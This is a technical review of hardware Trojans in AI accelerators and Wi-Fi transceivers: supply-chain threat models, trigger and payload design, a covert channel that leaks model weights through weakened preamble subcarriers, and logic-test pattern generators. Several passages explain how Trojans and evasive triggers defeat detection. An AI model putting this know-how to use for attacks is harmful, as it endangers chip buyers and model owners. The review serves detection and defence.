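# Detecting hardware Trojans in AI accelerator chips and RF transceivers after fabrication

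## How a chip can be altered, and what a tester has to work with

A hardware Trojan is circuitry that someone has maliciously added to or altered in a chip. It may corrupt the chip's results, shut the chip down, or leak data such as encryption keys. The same change made by accident would be an ordinary fault. Engineers can look for Trojans in the design files before a chip is made, or in the finished chip. To test a finished chip, they can feed it inputs and check its logic, compare an AI chip's answers with those of a trusted software copy of the model, measure its power draw and electromagnetic emission, image its layers, or, if it has a radio, analyse its signal. Nearly all the evidence on how well these tests work comes from Trojans that researchers built themselves, since Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*,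 knew of no confirmed case in the wild.

### From design files to a packaged chip

Designers first describe a chip's behaviour in a language such as Verilog, stating which values move between which storage elements on each clock tick. Engineers call this a register-transfer level description. The designers seldom write all of it themselves. Processors, memory controllers and radios often come from other companies as ready-made intellectual property (IP) blocks. Software then translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. More software places every gate on the silicon and routes the wires, producing the layout, a file of geometric shapes for each layer of the chip.

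Many companies pay an outside design house to produce the layout, and most send it to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry prints the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer and often packages the chips too. An assembly firm mounts them on boards, and a brand-name manufacturer sells the device. Karri and Rajendran described this loss of control in 2010. By then, chip companies were outsourcing even the testing of their finished devices. The US Department of Defense accounted for only one or two per cent of world chip consumption, so it had little influence over where chips were made.

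An attacker can insert a Trojan during most of these steps. Sisejkovic and colleagues score each step for the attacker's effort and the likely impact. Effort is *E* = *κ*/*τ*, where *κ* runs from 1 for readable source text to 5 for a finished device, and *τ* is 1 in a trusted setting and 2 in an untrusted one. Impact is *I* = *τ* × *δ*, where *δ* is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 if not. An outside design house working on source text scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, the worst combination in the study. A foundry employee who edits the layout scores 1.5 and 4, and a seller who swaps genuine devices for infected ones scores 2.5 and 2.

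These numbers are judgements combined by a formula, but a second group reached the same ranking by another method. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) give a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer a severity of 10. The severity falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows which input combinations almost never occur and can tie a Trojan to one of them, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect.

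Rekhi and colleagues rule out insertion once the chip is in its package, whereas Sisejkovic and colleagues allow for an assembly firm that adds an antenna inside the package and a seller who swaps devices. They differ mostly in definition, because neither act changes the original chip's circuitry, but a buyer would care about both acts.

Which reference a tester can trust depends on where the Trojan entered the design. If it arrived inside a bought-in block, it is in the source code, the netlist and the layout, so a chip that matches its layout perfectly is still infected. Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues (2018) assume a clean netlist and a dishonest foundry in *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing*. Jain, Zhou and Guin do the same in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, and treat bought-in blocks as a separate problem. Much of the research on testing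 finished chips assumes a clean netlist, which is a large assumption for a chip full of other companies' blocks.

### Trigger and payload

Most Trojans have a trigger, which controls when the Trojan acts, and a payload, which does the harm. A small circuit that Dupuis and colleagues use shows how little hardware a trigger needs.

In one example, the original design has two groups of eight wires, and a tree of OR gates over each group outputs 1 if any wire in the group carries a 1. The two outputs feed an AND gate. The attacker adds a trigger, a NOR gate that takes the same two outputs as its inputs. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0, so the trigger outputs 1 only when all sixteen wires are 0. With random inputs, that happens on average once in 2¹⁶ (65,536) patterns, but the attacker knows the condition and can set all the wires to 0. For a payload, the attacker can put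 an XOR gate in another wire of the chip, so that the wire's value flips whenever the trigger outputs 1.

Engineers call this trigger combinational because it depends only on the signals present at one moment. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes sequential triggers, which depend on a series of events and usually contain a counter or other storage. If the NOR gate above drove a counter, the rare pattern might have to occur a thousand times before anything happened. Jain and colleagues also describe an analogue trigger, a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a neighbouring wire switches and slowly leaks it away. Only unusually rapid switching charges the capacitor enough to set off the payload.

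An always-on Trojan has no trigger and is active whenever the chip runs. Mukherjee, Rajendran and Chakraborty (2022), in *A comprehensive survey of physical and logic testing techniques*, also include Trojans that act when a free-running counter reaches its end, but such a counter is a trigger by the definition above. Without a trigger, the XOR payload would corrupt the chip's results from the start, and the chip would fail its first test. An always-on Trojan can therefore pass testing only if its payload doesn't change the results, for instance if it copies data to somewhere an outsider can pick it up. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, built an always-on Trojan that leaks a neural network through a device's Wi-Fi signal.

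Taxonomies of Trojans draw many more distinctions, two of which matter to a tester. The first is between Trojans that add gates or transistors and "parametric" ones that only modify existing circuitry, for example by changing a transistor's chemical doping. An added gate takes up space and draws current, but a modified transistor may need no noticeable extra space or current. The second is how much the attacker had to know about the design. Anyone can cut into a few signals and cause an eventual failure, as Dupuis and colleagues point out, but an attacker who wants to transmit a particular internal value has to understand the design well enough to find it. A Trojan that leaks data has to connect to that data, and the designer at least knows where on the chip the data sits.

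### Why production testing misses Trojans

Manufacturers test every chip before it leaves the factory, but these tests are designed to find manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire or a transistor that switches too slowly, rather than added circuits. To make the inside of the chip testable, designers connect its storage elements into scan chains, through which a test machine can load chosen values and read back the results. Software uses the netlist and a list of assumed faults to choose which values to load. The classic assumed fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire always carries 0 or always carries 1.

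In the AND gate example, three input patterns, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), are enough to expose all single stuck-at faults on the gate's inputs and output. The software has no reason to include (0, 0), because it exposes no further stuck-at faults, but (0, 0) is the only pattern that triggers the Trojan. The tests can therefore achieve complete coverage of the gate by the industry's own measure and never trigger the Trojan. The software also generates no patterns for the extra NOR gate, because that gate is not in the netlist.

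Testers also have little time. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google (2025) write that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have defects that the factory tests missed, against an industry expectation of 100 to 500. Nobody was trying to hide these defects, although some developed only after the chips had entered service, so the factory could not have caught them all.

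Jain and colleagues note that the foundry often runs the production tests itself and so has the test patterns. A malicious foundry can therefore design a Trojan that none of the patterns activates. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one broad class of defects, more than 90% of detections happen by chance and not because of the fault model behind the patterns. Chance detection is some help against random defects but much less against an attacker who can check every pattern in advance. An always-on Trojan that leaves the chip's logic values correct passes any test of those values, so an attacker can design one without having the patterns.

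### The accelerator and the radio

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a block of one, built to run neural networks quickly. A neural network consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running it means multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products, millions or billions of times. A large array of arithmetic units does this in parallel, and on-chip memory keeps weights and intermediate results close to the array. Weights that do not fit stay in separate memory chips. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that accelerators generally move data on a fixed schedule, without the branching of an ordinary program. This helps a tester, because two runs of the same network on the same input should look much alike from outside the chip. The weights can be the most valuable thing on the chip, and a Trojan can read them from memory without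 changing the arithmetic.

An RF transceiver is a circuit that sends and receives radio signals. Its digital baseband turns a message's bits into numbers that describe the wave to be sent. Its analogue front end converts those numbers into a voltage, shifts the signal up to radio frequency, amplifies it and drives the antenna. To receive a signal, the transceiver runs these steps in reverse. According to *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026), some published Trojans interfere with the numbers in the baseband, and others vary the amplitude or frequency of the wave in the front end.

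The numbers in that stream come in pairs called I/Q samples (in-phase and quadrature). The signal's amplitude at a given moment is √(*I*² + *Q*²), and its phase is the angle of the point (*I*, *Q*) around the origin. A sample with *I* = *Q* = 1.472 has an amplitude of about 2.08 and a phase of 45 degrees. A Trojan that hides data in a transmission has to move some of these points at least slightly.

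Wi-Fi devices send data in frames, each made up of a preamble, a short header that gives the length and format, and the data itself. The first part of the preamble occupies 12 of 64 narrow frequency slots, and in each of the 12 the Wi-Fi standard sets *I* and *Q* either both to 1.472 or both to −1.472. A receiver uses this part to detect the start of the frame, adjust its gain and synchronise its timing. It then uses a longer sequence to estimate how the path through the air has distorted the signal. Because the correct preamble values are public, a tester can know what the preamble should contain without having the chip's layout, though a real transmitter never produces those values exactly.

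Noise makes all of this harder to measure. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is signal power divided by noise power, and engineers give it in decibels as 10 log₁₀(*P*signal/*P*noise). Barbaza and colleagues put a usable Wi-Fi link at around 20 dB, where the signal is about a hundred times as powerful as the noise. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the noise has about a tenth of the signal's amplitude. If a Trojan changes the signal's amplitude by one per cent, the change is only about a tenth the size of the noise, which is too small to see in any single sample.

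Phones and many cameras, drones and wireless sensors contain both an AI accelerator and a radio, and manufacturers are placing the two closer together. In March 2026 the chipmaker NXP (2026) announced a processor for health monitors, industrial gateways and smart-home hubs that puts an accelerator in one package with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a third low-power radio. The next day Synaptics (2026) announced a single chip with AI functions and Wi-Fi 7, and Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54LM20A* datasheet covers a variant with an accelerator beside its 2.4 GHz radio. If the accelerator and radio share a piece of silicon, a Trojan needs only some extra wiring to carry weights from the memory to the transmitter. If they are separate chips, the data has to cross a connection between them, where a tester may be able to monitor it. Data-centre accelerators normally communicate through cables and have no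 radio, so the radio tests do not apply to them, but the tests of logic, outputs, power and layout do.

### Variation, golden chips and two kinds of error

Manufacturing leaves small differences between the transistors of chips with the same design. This process variation changes how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks (*ClusterBench*, 2026). For *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues collected more than 18,800 hours of data from graphics processors, the most common AI accelerators, in several large computing clusters. Within a cluster, processors of the same model differed in performance by 8% on average and by up to 22%. These figures overstate the variation in the silicon itself, because power management turns small physical differences into larger differences in speed, but they give an idea of the variation a tester has to deal with.

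A spread like that can easily hide a small Trojan. Dupuis and colleagues describe one method, designed with process variation in mind, that found Trojans only if they made up more than 0.4% of the chip's gates. On a chip with a billion gates, that is four million gates, while the trigger described earlier needs only one. Mukherjee and colleagues add that when a tester does see a deviation, it is hard to tell whether a Trojan or ordinary variation caused it.

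The usual remedy is to compare the suspect chip with golden chips, meaning chips known to be free of Trojans. Confirming that a chip is clean means stripping it layer by layer and reconstructing its circuit, which is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. A laboratory can measure a few chips before taking them apart and keep the recordings as the reference, but the argument then depends on the other chips having come from the same Trojan-free masks. Dupuis and colleagues state that taking one chip apart supports no conclusion about the rest. A simulation of the clean design can sometimes replace the golden chip, but it has to be extremely accurate.

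Any test that compares measurements needs a threshold, and any threshold produces errors. A false alarm is a clean chip flagged as infected, and a miss is an infected chip passed as clean. Suppose measurements of clean chips are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and a Trojan raises the measured value by *d*. A tester who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean chips sets the threshold 1.645*σ* above the clean average. If *d* is 3*σ*, the test misses about 9% of infected chips. If *d* is 0.5*σ*, it misses about 87%. Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips, so beyond a certain point a better instrument does not help. The tester then needs a measurement that varies less between clean chips or that the Trojan changes more.

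### What four testers hold

A tester's options depend on which design files and test access they have. The chip's designer has the most: the netlist, the layout, the test patterns and usually access to the scan chains. Even the designer's files can have gaps, because a supplier may deliver a block as finished layout without its source code.

The buyer of a finished device has the chip, its public documentation and, if the buyer supplied the AI model, an exact copy of the weights. The buyer can also observe the device in normal use, and often has many units. Manufacturers commonly encrypt or destroy the test interface before they release a chip, so the buyer often has no scan access. Sisejkovic and colleagues rank the effort of working out a design from 1 when starting from source text to 5 when starting from a finished device, as the buyer does.

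An outside laboratory has equipment that most buyers lack. TechInsights' *Bestechnic BES2800BP Wi-Fi 6/BT 5.4 Combo SoC Floorplan Analysis* (2026) is a commercial example of such a laboratory's work, on a chip that combines an accelerator with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A floorplan shows where the large blocks are, which helps a tester decide where to measure, but it does not show every gate. To account for every gate, the laboratory needs the layout from its client or the time to reconstruct the circuit.

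A government inspector may have the legal power to demand design files and to pick sample chips at random, and can hire the laboratory.

| Tester | Logic testing | Output comparison | Power and emissions | Imaging | Radio measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Yes, with netlist and scan access | Yes | Yes, against golden chips or simulation | Yes, against the layout | Yes |
| Buyer of a device | Only through the normal inputs | Yes, with a copy of the model | Mostly one device against another | Rarely | Yes, with a suitable receiver |
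| Outside laboratory | As far as the client's files allow | Yes, if the client supplies the model | Yes, better with golden chips | Yes; a full check needs the layout | Yes |
| Government inspector | If the law gives access to the netlist | If the law gives access to the model | Yes, through a laboratory | Yes, through a laboratory | Yes |

An inspector has less to work with than the table suggests, because design files from the company under inspection are only as trustworthy as the company. A company that put a Trojan in its own chip can hand over a layout that already contains it, so the chip and the layout will match. Radio measurement suffers less from this problem, because an inspector can check the signal against the Wi-Fi standard, which does not come from the company.

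## The hard case: a Trojan that leaks AI model weights over Wi-Fi

Barbaza and colleagues at Sorbonne University built an always-on Trojan that sends a neural network's weights out of a device one byte at a time, hidden in Wi-Fi frames that the device would send anyway. A message hidden in legitimate transmissions is called a covert channel. To read it, the attacker needs a rogue receiver, a radio configured to extract the hidden data from each frame.

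The attacker in this scenario is the company that designed the device, the foundry that made the chip, or someone who pays one of them. The victim buys the device, loads a model onto it and uses it normally. The attacker already knows the model's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers, and lacks only the weights. The attacker never has to touch the device, but the rogue receiver must be within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors and over 100 metres outdoors. A tester has no trigger to look for, and the Trojan should not degrade the accelerator's outputs or the radio link.

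### What changes in the chip and its signal

The Trojan adds a path from the memory that holds the weights to the block that generates the preamble, and it alters that block. An infected transmitter makes some of the 12 subcarriers (frequency slots) in the first part of the preamble weaker than the standard requires. The byte it is leaking determines which subcarriers it weakens.

Barbaza and colleagues settled on a reduction of 15%. On a subcarrier where *I* and *Q* are both 1.472, this lowers each to 1.251, so the amplitude falls from about 2.08 to 1.77 while the phase stays at 45 degrees. At an SNR of 20 dB, the reduction is larger than the typical noise, but an ordinary receiver discards this part of the preamble after synchronising, so it misses the change.

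The rest of the frame, including the second part of the preamble, the header and the frame data, stays the same. To check whether the Trojan degraded the radio link, they measured the legitimate receiver's bit error rate, the fraction of bits it gets wrong, at a range of SNRs for a clean transmitter and for infected ones that used different reductions. With reductions of up to 15%, the error rates matched those of the clean transmitter. At 20% and above, the receiver made more errors. A tester who measures only the error rate would therefore detect a 20% reduction but miss a 15% one.

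By design, the accelerator's results should not change either, but nobody has yet checked this on a working accelerator.

The Trojan is also small. The logic in the digital baseband grew from 35,751 to 36,104 units, an increase of 353, or about 1%. The number of registers, which each store one bit, fell from 56,015 to 55,916. Adding a Trojan should not reduce the number of registers, so the design software probably optimised the two versions differently. This may also account for some of the extra logic, so 353 is a rough figure.

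That 1% is a share of the baseband alone. If the baseband made up a quarter of a chip's logic, the Trojan would add about 0.25% to the whole chip, which is below the 0.4% limit of the detection method that Dupuis and colleagues describe. But the count leaves out the wiring and memory access that the Trojan would need on a real chip.

### How fast the weights leak

The Trojan leaks one byte per frame, so its speed depends on how many frames the device sends. Barbaza and colleagues add up the time for one full-sized frame at 54 megabits per second. The device waits 28 microseconds for the channel to be free, then takes 20 microseconds to send the preamble and header and 224 to send 1,500 bytes of frame data. After a pause of 10 microseconds, the receiver takes 40 to acknowledge the frame. The total is 322 microseconds per frame, so the Trojan leaks about 3,105 bytes per second.

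Shorter frames leak data faster because each frame carries one leaked byte regardless of its length. If the frame data takes *d* microseconds, the leak rate is 1,000,000/(98 + *d*) bytes per second. Even with no frame data, the rate could not exceed about 10,200 bytes per second under these timings.

They used this rate to calculate how long five models would take to leak, then sent the models over the covert channel to test how well the stolen copies worked. Two of the five are versions of LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One stores each weight in 32 bits, and the other is quantised, meaning its weights are rounded to 8 bits.

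| Model | Task | Size in bytes | Time for one copy | Copies at 20 dB | Total time at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, quantised | Reading digits | 61,470 | 20 seconds | 1 | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5 | Reading digits | 246,824 | 79 seconds | 3 | About 4 minutes |
| YOLO11n | Finding objects in images | 10,464,992 | 56 minutes | 9 | About 8.4 hours |
| Spiking network | Recognising gestures | 16,954,240 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 9 | About 13.7 hours |
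| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying images | 21,932,128 | 1 hour 58 minutes | 9 | About 17.7 hours |

The last two columns matter because the rogue receiver makes mistakes. At an SNR of 30 dB, it got fewer than one bit in 100 million wrong, and a single copy of each model worked as well as the original. At 20 dB, the paper's minimum for reliable high-speed Wi-Fi, it got about 7 bits in 10,000 wrong, or about 123,000 of the 175 million bits in MobileNetV3-Large.

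Some models tolerate errors much better than others. MobileNetV3-Large started to lose accuracy at error rates below one in 10 million, whereas the quantised LeNet-5 stayed accurate until the rate passed one in 1,000. The number format partly explains the difference. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, some bits set the scale of the number, so one wrong bit can make the weight enormous. The largest possible error in an 8-bit weight is much smaller.

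The attacker can correct most errors by collecting several copies of the model and taking the majority value for each bit. Three copies were enough for the 32-bit LeNet-5 at 20 dB, and nine were enough for every model. Nine copies of the largest model would take nearly 18 hours at 20 dB, so the claim that even this model leaks within two hours holds for a good connection.

All these times assume that the device transmits full-sized frames without a break, which few devices do. At that frame size, each leaked byte needs 1,500 bytes of ordinary traffic, so leaking one copy of MobileNetV3-Large takes about 33 gigabytes. A camera that streams video at 4 megabits per second sends about 333 full frames per second and would leak one copy in about 18 hours. A sensor that sends one frame per second would take about 254 days. The leak pauses whenever the device stops transmitting and resumes when it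 starts again.

### Which secrets are at risk

Stealing a large language model this way would take far too long. At 3,105 bytes per second, leaking one copy of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about 261 days of continuous transmission. The device would also have to send about 105 terabytes of ordinary data in that time, which its owner would probably notice.

The models at risk are the small ones on edge devices, such as cameras and sensors that run AI themselves instead of sending data to a server. Small models are becoming more capable. Killian (2026), in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*, reported on a language model that runs on a chip with 16 megabytes of flash memory. At 3,105 bytes per second, the entire contents of that memory would leak in about an hour and a half.

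Short secrets can leak almost immediately. Díaz Rizo (2023), in *Security and Trust for Wireless Integrated Circuits*, had already used the same kind of covert channel to leak a 128-bit encryption key from a transmitter. The key is 16 bytes, so one copy takes 16 frames, or about 5 milliseconds of continuous traffic. Díaz Rizo recovered the key even at the worst SNR tested, and the Trojan increased the baseband's area by only 0.109%.

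A Trojan that leaks only a key is also harder for a tester to catch, because it could use a trigger and stay silent except for a few frames. Leaking a whole model requires altering millions of frames, which gives a tester many chances to detect the Trojan. Barbaza and colleagues mention that their Trojan could have a trigger too, although they did not build that version.

### What the experiment left out

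Barbaza and colleagues used two software-defined radio boards instead of manufacturing a chip. One board was the infected transmitter and the other was the rogue receiver. Each board has an RF transceiver chip and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a separate chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. The FPGA could not fit both the baseband and an AI accelerator, so they left out the accelerator and supplied the weights from outside. They describe the work as the first hardware demonstration of a model leaking from a chip that runs it, but no chip in the experiment ran the model.

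They argue that the accelerator makes no difference, because every accelerator keeps weights in memory and the Trojan only has to read them. This is plausible for a single chip that holds both an accelerator and a radio, like the one Synaptics announced. But a real Trojan would need wires across the chip and would have to read memory that the accelerator is also using. The experiment didn't test either condition, or models whose weights stay encrypted until the accelerator needs them.

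The radio results are the strongest part of the work, since they come from measurements of real transmissions. The evidence that the chip would look normal is much weaker. The paper reports no appreciable increase in power but gives no figures, so a tester can't tell from it how sensitive a power measurement has to be. An FPGA also can't show what the Trojan would look like in the layout of a manufactured chip, or how its effects would compare with process variation across a batch of chips.

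### An earlier Trojan in an analogue accelerator

Barbaza and colleagues also call their Trojan the first built specifically to leak AI models. But two years earlier, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues had simulated a Trojan that did this through a chip's power draw (*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, 2023). Their target was an analogue accelerator, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a series of pulses.

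Normally many converters work at once, so an attacker can learn little about any one weight from the chip's power draw. A particular pattern of pixels in an input image triggers the Trojan, and its payload then silences all the converters except one. The attacker can work out a single weight from the pulses that remain in the power draw. In simulations of a small network for reading digits, Wu and colleagues recovered more than 90% of the weights for each of four memory technologies, although they recovered only 64% for one of them with a less precise converter.

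This Trojan is harder to exploit than the Wi-Fi one because the attacker needs physical access to the device, control of its inputs and an oscilloscope on its power supply. It also interferes with the accelerator while active, so a tester who happened to trigger it could notice wrong answers. The Wi-Fi Trojan produces no wrong answers for a tester to notice, but it is always on, so it can't avoid detection by staying dormant during a test.

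### The case against four detection methods

Barbaza and colleagues considered four ways to find the Trojan in the chip and rejected all four by argument, without running tests. They expect the Trojan to be too small to spot by reverse engineering, the costly layer-by-layer reconstruction of a chip, and the victim has no clean design to compare the result with. Logic testing is meant to set off rare triggers, which this Trojan doesn't have, and it requires a gate-level description that the victim lacks. Side-channel fingerprinting compares a chip's power draw, emissions, timing and temperature with those of golden chips. The victim has no golden chips, and Barbaza and colleagues expect noise and normal variation to hide the difference anyway. Information flow tracking checks whether sensitive data in a design can reach places it shouldn't. They accept that it could reveal the path from the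 weight memory to the preamble block, but it requires source code that the victim doesn't have.

They are also pessimistic about testing the radio signal. *Leaking Wireless ICs via Hardware Trojan-Infected Synchronization*, which introduced this covert channel, reports that the channel evades both testing and monitoring during use. For reductions below 15%, Abdelazim and colleagues list one exception, a neural network trained to recognise covert channels. Barbaza and colleagues doubt that a victim could build a receiver to read the preamble.

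Many of these objections apply only to a buyer who has no design files. A designer who sent a clean layout to a dishonest foundry can compare the finished chip with that layout. Information flow tracking would not help this designer, because the foundry added the leak path after the source code was finished. That tracking could help a company that bought an infected radio block and received the source code with it.

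The objection to logic testing is also weaker for a designer. The Trojan changes the numbers that the baseband produces for the preamble, and no rare event is needed to trigger the change. A designer with the netlist and scan access could load some weights into memory, read those numbers and compare them with the correct ones. Ordinary production tests might do this by chance, if the foundry that runs them is honest.

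## Testing the chip's logic for rare triggers

In a logic test, the tester tries to activate a Trojan's trigger on the test bench and catch the wrong result. The tester starts from a Trojan-free netlist. Software simulates it with many random inputs and counts how often each signal takes the values 0 and 1. The software lists a signal as rare if it takes either value less often than a chosen threshold, such as 10% of the time. An attacker who wants a trigger that seldom activates would probably build it from these signals. The software then searches for input patterns that drive rare signals to their rare values, ideally many at once, and calculates how a clean chip would respond to each pattern. The tester loads the patterns into the real chip through its scan chains and compares its responses with the calculated ones.

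Dupuis and colleagues point out that the tester needs no golden chip, because the calculated responses serve as the reference. Process variation hardly matters either, because a slower chip still produces the same logic values. A single-gate Trojan is therefore no harder to detect than a large one if the tester triggers it and the wrong value reaches an output.

### The odds of triggering a Trojan by chance

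Suppose a trigger fires only when four independent signals all take their rare values at once, and each signal does so in 10% of random patterns. The trigger then fires in 0.1⁴ of patterns, or one in 10,000. After *n* patterns, the chance that it has never fired is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 37% after 10,000 patterns and 1% after 46,000. A machine that applies a million patterns per second would apply 46,000 in about a twentieth of a second.

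Suppose a trigger fires only when 16 independent signals all take their rare values at once, and each signal does so in one of every ten random test patterns. The trigger then fires about once in 10¹⁶ patterns. A machine that applies a million patterns per second would take about 317 years to apply that many.

In a real circuit, some rare signal values always occur together and others never can. The attacker has to pick a combination that is possible, and the tester doesn't know which one. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues calculate in *DETERRENT* (2022) that 150 rare signals allow about 20 million combinations of four. Testing each one with a separate pattern would take far too long on a large chip, so pattern generators look for patterns that each cover many combinations.

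### Driving rare signals many times

"MERO," a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, describes a generator of the same name that produces test patterns to drive every rare signal to its rare value many times. The generator starts with 100,000 random patterns and sorts them by how many rare signals each one sets to their rare values. Beginning with the best pattern, it flips one bit at a time and keeps each flip that increases this count. It stops once every rare signal has taken its rare value at least *N* times, with *N* set to 1,000 in most of the experiments.

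To see why this helps, take a trigger with *q* independent signals, whose rare values have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_q. If the first signal takes its rare value *N* times, the others will happen to match it on a fraction *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*_q of those occasions. The expected number of times the trigger fires is

*S* = *c* × *N* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*_q

where *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the patterns. With *N* = 1,000, *c* = 1 and probabilities of 10%, a four-signal trigger should fire once during the test. An eight-signal trigger should fire 0.0001 times, so repetition alone does little against it.

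Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO in simulation on eight small circuits, the largest with 6,500 nodes. For Trojans with four-signal triggers, test patterns designed to find stuck-at faults triggered 20% and detected 13%, while MERO's patterns triggered 93.5% and detected 83%. Some Trojans were triggered but not detected because the wrong value never reached a point where the tester could observe it.

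These triggers were fairly easy to activate, though. The threshold for a rare signal was 20%, and four independent signals at 20% coincide about once in 625 patterns. Random patterns triggered 89% of the Trojans, so MERO's main advantage was that it needed about 85% fewer patterns. *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware* later reported that MERO had poor coverage when the odds of triggering were one in a million or less. The paper's generator combined a genetic algorithm, which derives new patterns from the best earlier ones, with a satisfiability solver.

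### Calculating which signals can coincide

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a set of logical conditions and either finds an input that meets them all or proves that none exists. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, built TARMAC, which uses such a solver to generate test patterns. TARMAC picks a rare signal at random, then tries to add others one by one. It keeps each new signal only if the solver can find an input that gives every signal in the set its rare value. When no more signals fit, the solver produces a test pattern for the whole set.

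That one pattern activates every trigger whose signals all belong to the set. If the set has 50 rare signals, the pattern covers about 537 million possible eight-signal triggers. MERO starts with random patterns and can improve them only by flipping bits. Lyu and Mishra found that it almost never activated the rarest signals, while it activated easier ones far more than 1,000 times.

A comparison of TARMAC and MERO covered nine circuits, with 1,000 random eight-signal triggers for each circuit and the same number of patterns from both generators. TARMAC fired 93.1% of the triggers on average and MERO 30.7%. On a small processor of about 25,000 gates, the figures were 95.6% and 0.2%. These are percentages of triggers fired, so the share of Trojans a tester would detect is probably lower, as it was for MERO.

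DETERRENT uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, to build sets of rare signals that can occur at the same time. The reward is the square of the set's size, which favours large sets. A solver then turns the largest sets into test patterns. On four circuits of 775 to 3,513 gates, DETERRENT activated an average of 95.75% of four-signal triggers, compared with 83.5% for TARMAC and 10% for a commercial tool that generates factory tests. On a processor with 23,511 gates, DETERRENT activated 97% of the triggers with 1,304 patterns, while TARMAC activated all of them with 25,000.

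Gohil and colleagues report that DETERRENT needed 169 times fewer test patterns on average than earlier generators. Nearly all of that average comes from two of the seven circuits, which had 663-fold and 514-fold reductions. On the other five, the reduction ranged from 1.01-fold to about 5-fold.

### When the attacker chooses the trigger

Much of the same team then published an attack on this kind of testing. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that researchers had tested the generators only on Trojans triggered by randomly chosen combinations of rare signals. A real attacker would choose a combination that test patterns are unlikely to produce. The team used reinforcement learning to choose such combinations for eight designs of up to 193,141 gates, then applied patterns from several published generators. The attacker in this experiment knew which generators the tester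 might use but not the exact patterns.

The table gives the average share of four-signal Trojans that each set of patterns triggered.

| Test patterns | Trojans placed at random | Trojans chosen to evade testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| MERO | 20% | 10% |
| Genetic algorithm with solver | 48.5% | 12% |
| TARMAC | 86% | 25% |
| All generators together | 86% | 36% |

When the team used more than four signals per trigger on the three largest designs, TARMAC's success fell further, eventually to zero.

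Some of the failures didn't depend on the attacker's skill. TARMAC triggered 99% of the randomly placed Trojans in a processor with 158,265 gates, but only 52% in an encryption circuit of similar size and 38% in a GPS circuit. The team had rewritten most of the generators and ran each for 24 hours, so the originals might do better with more time. The experiment didn't include DETERRENT. Still, the coverage figures above 90% come from tests against an attacker who picks signals at random, and a tester shouldn't expect the same results against an attacker who chooses them carefully.

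In all these tests, the tester also had full scan access, meaning control of every register in the design, which many testers don't have.

### Larger chips and missing netlists

Real chips are much larger than the circuits in these experiments. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) puts the usual academic circuits at 1,000 to 10,000 gates and production netlists at 1 million to 100 million gates. A modern chip can have tens of billions of transistors.

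Finding the rare signals is manageable even in large netlists. Popryho and colleagues used a long-established method that works through the netlist gate by gate, without random simulation, and scores how hard it is to set each signal to 0 and to 1. Every input to the chip scores 1 for both values. An OR gate's score for 0 is the sum of its inputs' scores for 0, plus 1. Its score for 1 is the lowest of its inputs' scores for 1, plus 1. A tree of two-input OR gates over eight chip inputs therefore scores 15 for a 0 and 4 for a 1, so the software marks 0 as the output's hard value. On a netlist with 2.24 million connections, the scoring took about 16 minutes.

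Working out which rare signals can coincide is the harder part. DETERRENT checks every pair in advance, which took about half a million checks for the 1,005 rare signals in its largest circuit. A million rare signals would require about 500 billion. ATTRITION kept the list for its larger designs to about 1,000 signals or fewer by lowering the threshold for counting a signal as rare, to 0.4% for the GPS circuit. But six independent signals that each take their rare value in 1% of patterns would coincide only once in 10¹² patterns on average, and none of them would be on the GPS circuit's list. A tester can divide a chip into blocks and test each separately, but may then miss a trigger that combines signals from several blocks.

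Other recent work tries to detect Trojans without a trusted netlist. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) describes software that ranks the gates in a netlist by how unusual their connections are, so engineers can inspect the most suspicious ones first. This is useful for a purchased circuit block, whose netlist may already contain a Trojan, but it can't reveal anything a foundry adds later. Popryho and colleagues also inserted Trojan-like circuits into large netlists to test machine-learning detectors, and the representative models they tried failed to find them.

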